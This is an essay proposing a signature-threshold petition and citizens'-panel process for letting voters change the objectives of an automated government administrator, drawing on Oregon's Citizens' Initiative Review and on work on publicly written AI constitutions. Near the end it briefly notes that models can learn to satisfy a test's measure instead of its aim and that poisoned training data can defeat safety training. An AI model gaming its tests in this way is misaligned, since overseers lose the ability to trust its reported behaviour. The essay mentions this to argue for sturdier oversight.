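Oregon holds a Citizens' Initiative Review before the vote on some ballot measures. A panel of 20 to 24 voters, drawn by lot to resemble the electorate, spends four or five days examining a measure and questioning both campaigns and independent experts. The panel then writes a page with the main facts and the best arguments on each side, which the state prints in the official pamphlet that every voter receives. Other states have also tried the review.

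*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments on 13 of these reviews, held in five states between 2010 and 2018. The experiments showed the panel's page to some of 10,872 voters, then asked all of them true-or-false questions about the measures. Reading the page raised the share of correct answers by about ten percentage points, and Democrats and Republicans gained about equally. People who read both the page and the official guide got about 60% right, against 49% for those who read only the guide.

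The first review, on prison sentences, brought no improvement. Readers seemed to do worse on three of 69 questions, though these could be chance results. The experiments also showed people the page, whereas in real elections just over 40% of Oregon's voters look it up, so the effect on the whole electorate must be smaller.

### A design for eight million adults

The author devised the following trigger, and its country, plans and prices are invented. An automated administrator plans the country's railways, roads and housing. It gives each plan a score in millions of euros and chooses the lowest:

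cost + lost travel time + damage from emissions

The formula ignores the harm to people who must leave their homes. Petitioners want to add a fourth term, where r is a sum in euros:

r × number of people forced to move

The administrator is considering three routes for a railway. The table gives their scores today and at two values of r.

| Route | Cost | Travel time | Emissions | Score today | People forced to move | Score at r = €60,000 | Score at r = €120,000 |
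|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, through a housing district | 900 | 400 | 100 | 1,400 | 3,000 | 1,580 | 1,760 |
| B, around its edge | 960 | 410 | 105 | 1,475 | 1,200 | 1,547 | 1,619 |
| C, mostly in a tunnel | 1,050 | 420 | 110 | 1,580 | 200 | 1,592 | 1,604 |

Route A ranks first today. Route B ranks first once r passes about €41,700, and Route C does above €105,000. The €41,700 threshold is the €75 million gap between the scores of Routes A and B, divided by the 1,800 people spared.

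**Filing.** A committee of 15 voters files the petition and asks for r to be €120,000. A public office independent of the operator helps with the wording for free and writes a neutral title. The committee may state a weight, a charter clause or a set of cases the system should decide differently. An independent tribunal checks the petition's form within a month.

**Admissibility.** Once 8,000 people (0.1% of adults) have signed, the tribunal rules on the proposal's content while signing continues. It may refuse a proposal that discriminates or violates basic rights, and it runs the software with the proposed change to see who would be worse off. The committee can appeal to the country's highest court, which has 30 days to decide.

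People have 18 months to sign the petition, online or at a machine in a town hall. A separate body runs the signing system and counts the signatures, and neither the operator nor the public learns who signed.

**A public account at 0.5%.** Once 40,000 people have signed, the operator has 60 days to publish what the administrator would do on every planned project at several values of r. Outside engineers repeat the calculation. Parliament may then adopt the change without a public vote.

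**A panel at 2%.** When 160,000 people have signed, the counting body draws 100 adults by lot to write a counter-proposal. They meet for 12 days over three months and can ask the engineers to test their ideas. The panel is larger than Oregon's because a minority is more likely to win a majority of seats by chance on a small panel. If 40% of adults wanted to sabotage the work, they would hold a majority on about 11% of panels of 24 but on fewer than 2% of panels of 100. A group that makes up 1% of the population would still have no member on 37% of the larger panels, so the panel must also hear from families who have had to move.

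Suppose the panel proposes €60,000 and a right to a new home in the same district, because it thinks the tunnel costs too much for the last thousand people. Oregon's panels explained measures that others had written, which is easier than drafting one. The petitioners' text therefore stays on the ballot whatever the panel writes.

**The vote.** Within six months, voters say yes or no to each text and mark which they prefer if both pass. To pass, a text needs a majority and an approval quorum of 15% of all adults, which is 1.2 million votes in favour. Italy's 2025 citizenship question would have passed under this rule, since nearly a fifth of the electorate voted for it.

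The winning text takes effect after four months, during which outsiders test the changed system. If the changed system does not match the text, the tribunal can suspend it and must put a corrected version to a vote within six months.

The whole process takes at most about 33 months, compared with 58 for a Swiss initiative without a counter-proposal. Families could still lose their homes while they wait, so from the second threshold until the vote, the operator may not evict anyone for a project whose route would change under the petition. Because this ban gives petitioners some of the power to delay that California's bail companies had, it covers only evictions and ends on a fixed date.

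The next table estimates the cost. The lower campaign figure uses €2.20 per signature, the amount available to the best-funded European initiative. The higher figure uses $15, the top Californian rate of 2026, and treats a dollar as a euro. Campaign costs are running totals.

| Step | Signatures | Per day over 18 months | Campaign's cost | Public cost of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content check | 8,000 | 15 | €17,600 to €120,000 | €50,000 |
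| Public account | 40,000 | 73 | €88,000 to €600,000 | €400,000 |
| Panel | 160,000 | 293 | €352,000 to €2.4 million | €1 million |
| Vote on an existing election day | No more needed | | Advertising | €8 million |
| Outside tests | No more needed | | None | €1.5 million |

A petition that reaches a public vote costs the public about €11 million, or €1.37 per adult. Most of that pays for the vote itself, so the country can afford to be generous at the earlier steps.

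### Who gains when the threshold moves

Suppose 120,000 people live where the administrator may want to build, and 40% of them sign. Their 48,000 signatures would be enough for a public account without any from people elsewhere. The table shows what they and two other groups would need if the panel's threshold changed.

| Threshold for a panel | Signatures | Other adults who must join the 48,000 | Share of 3 million drivers who must sign for a rival petition | Price to a building contractor at €15 each |
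|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 40,000 | None | 1.3% | €0.6 million |
| 1% | 80,000 | One in 246 | 2.7% | €1.2 million |
| 2% | 160,000 | One in 70 | 5.3% | €2.4 million |
| 5% | 400,000 | One in 22 | 13.3% | €6 million |

Raising the threshold from 2% to 5% would more than triple the outside support that the threatened residents need. The contractor would pay another €3.6 million, which is little to a company hoping to build a €900 million railway. At 0.5% the residents could get a panel by themselves, but so could almost any organised group, and the panels would soon be overloaded. Two thresholds let a small group force disclosure of the facts while reserving the expensive steps for petitions with wider support.

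Some groups also sign more readily than others. For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI and learned that richer neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish and so get better service than officials consider fair. If only 10% of the threatened residents signed, they would have 12,000 signatures and miss even the first threshold. Machines in town halls and free help with drafting would reduce this gap, but probably not close it.

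### Making the result take effect

A vote binds an automated government only if somebody outside it can tell whether its behaviour has changed. Officials may fail to carry out a decision without meaning to resist it. Civil servants in Amsterdam told Alfrink and colleagues that when a new council changes policy, nobody routinely updates the software that carried out the old policy.

For a written charter, testers can give the system the same few hundred planning cases before and after the amendment. If its choices barely differ, the tribunal can order a correction.

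Weights in a formula are easier to check, because anyone with the formula and the data can repeat the calculation. But the operator could obey the vote and still cancel its effect. Suppose voters set r at €60,000, which should move the railway from route A to route B. If the operator then counts each euro of cost as €1.56, A scores 2,084 and B 2,085, so the railway still takes route A, through the housing district. The operator could also define "forced to move" to exclude tenants. A binding result therefore has to fix the definition and stop the operator from changing the other weights without public notice and a new calculation.

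A trained model is the hardest case because no one can add a term to it, but developers can train one on a written text. In constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model learns first from answers revised to fit a list of principles and then from automated feedback based on the same list. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a version with public input, in which researchers condensed suggestions from 1,000 people into 75 principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. The resulting model matched the original on performance benchmarks and was less biased.

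So a publicly written text can shape a model without making it less capable. But voters cannot tell from overall scores whether the model follows the one principle they changed. *C3AI* (2025), a framework for writing and evaluating AI constitutions, looks at principles separately. AI agreed most with principles such as telling the truth, and disagreed most with principles such as carefully balancing all sides of controversial political issues. Some changes that voters approve may therefore be much harder to train into a model than others.

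For the relocation petition, testers could write 1,000 pairs of plans that differ mainly in how many people must move, and keep them secret so that the operator cannot train the model on them. Suppose that before the vote, the model chose the plan voters would now prefer in 48% of pairs, and that the rules require 80% afterwards. With 1,000 pairs, chance would shift the result by only about 2.5 points either way. The testers would also need cases on unrelated subjects to check whether retraining had changed anything else.

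A model can pass a test and still behave differently in use. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) assumes for its own proposal that developers can align a model with a document, but it lists reasons for doubt. Models sometimes learn to satisfy the measure instead of the aim behind it, and poisoned training data can defeat safety training. Testers should therefore also sample real decisions every few months and check the number of people forced to move against the forecast voters saw.

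If the model still fails after six months, the tribunal could require a separate, ordinary program that counts the people each plan displaces and sends any plan above a limit to human planners. This program would be cruder than a model that has learned the new aim, but anyone could check it.

### Published proposals for public AI

A limited search found no published proposal for a petition that would force a review of an automated government's objectives once it reached a set number of signatures. The closest proposal comes from Abiri (2026), who argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people accept rule by AI when institutions they recognise have written its rules. Public bodies would adopt a constitution for the AI, publish their reasons and amend it on a schedule. Citizens would have "a petition-for-change track with a duty to respond".

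Abiri does not say how many people must sign, or who decides whether a response is good enough. Without those details, the track would work much like the European Citizens' Initiative. He warns that consultation without consequences becomes theatre, and he wants appeals against individual decisions to lead to changes in the rules as well.

Beltoft and colleagues give more procedural detail in their proposal for an amendable constitution for a national AI model, with Denmark as their example. Any participant may ask a committee to mark a provision as contested. The committee agrees if the dispute persists after informed discussion, comes from a social group rather than just scattered individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The minority's wording then appears in the document beside the main wording, and a later review may promote it.

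This would suit petitioners who lose a vote, because their objection would stay on record for the next attempt. It would not settle where the railway goes, since a planner cannot build two routes to satisfy both wordings.

The researchers also simulated attacks on their process, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50. Developers held half the seats, and citizens drawn by lot held the rest. A run succeeded if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless. When hostile citizens proposed harmful provisions, the process succeeded in at least 95% of runs as long as no more than 55% of citizens were hostile. When they instead flooded the committee with false disputes, the success rate stayed that high until 80% of citizens were hostile.

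These results assume that every developer is honest. When at least three-quarters of citizens were hostile, typically almost everything the committee adopted was harmful if only a quarter of the seats were reserved for developers, but almost nothing was if three-quarters were reserved. In an automated government, the developers may work for the operator whose objectives people are challenging, so reserving seats for them would be unwise.

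The simulation's workload finding is more useful here. Even with no hostile citizens, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end, because the committee could handle only 20 per round. A panel that a single person could summon would have the same backlog problem, which is a good argument for a signature threshold.

Other research supports giving people more than a right of individual appeal. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design, using as an example a French system that flags welfare claimants for possible fraud. The paper distinguishes individual challenges from collective ones, and challenges in court from those made through other channels. The experts stressed that explanations and appeals achieve little if the policy behind a system conflicts with the values it is supposed to respect.

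### Unstable goals, clashing votes and uninformed voters

Planners need stable goals because a railway can take ten years to build, and a government that changed its weights every year would waste money on abandoned tunnels. The design could limit this by applying new weights only to projects without signed contracts, and by barring petitions on the same objective for four years after a vote. The bar would need an exception, perhaps for petitions with twice the signatures, because otherwise an opponent could file a weak petition to block a strong one. Swiss voters reject most initiatives, so frequent petitions need not mean frequent changes. Beltoft and colleagues would also keep basic commitments such as human rights relatively fixed and leave working rules open to revision.

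A harder problem is that separate votes may not produce a workable policy. Suppose voters decide separately on three limits for the railway: a cost of at most €950 million, at most 1,500 people forced to move, and travel time worth at most €405 million. If three equal groups of voters each support a different pair of limits, every limit passes with two-thirds of the vote, although nobody wanted all three. No route meets all three limits, because Route A forces too many people to move and Routes B and C cost too much.

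Weights cause less trouble than limits because a formula produces a plan whatever the weights. They can still conflict, since raising one weight makes every other aim count for less. Before each vote, the operator should therefore have to test the proposal together with everything voters have already approved, and the ballot should show which objective would give way. Parliaments also pass inconsistent laws, but they can bargain over a whole package. A panel drawn by lot could provide some of that benefit by reviewing all the objectives together every eight years and putting a revised set to voters.

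Critics may also say that most voters will not understand the question. Moeckli replies that there is no convincing reason to trust people to elect representatives but not to decide on policies, and cites research finding that referendum voters are competent. Gastil (2014), in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, takes the problem more seriously, accepting that busy voters rely on shortcuts such as party advice. He suggests a citizens' panel's findings as a better shortcut, because its members resemble other voters but have had time to study the measure.

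The Oregon experiments only partly support him. Readers of both the panel's page and the official guide still got about four in ten answers wrong. A public account of the trade-offs would help by simplifying the question. Voters would not need to understand the formula to decide whether sparing 1,800 people from losing their homes is worth another €60 million and slightly longer journeys.
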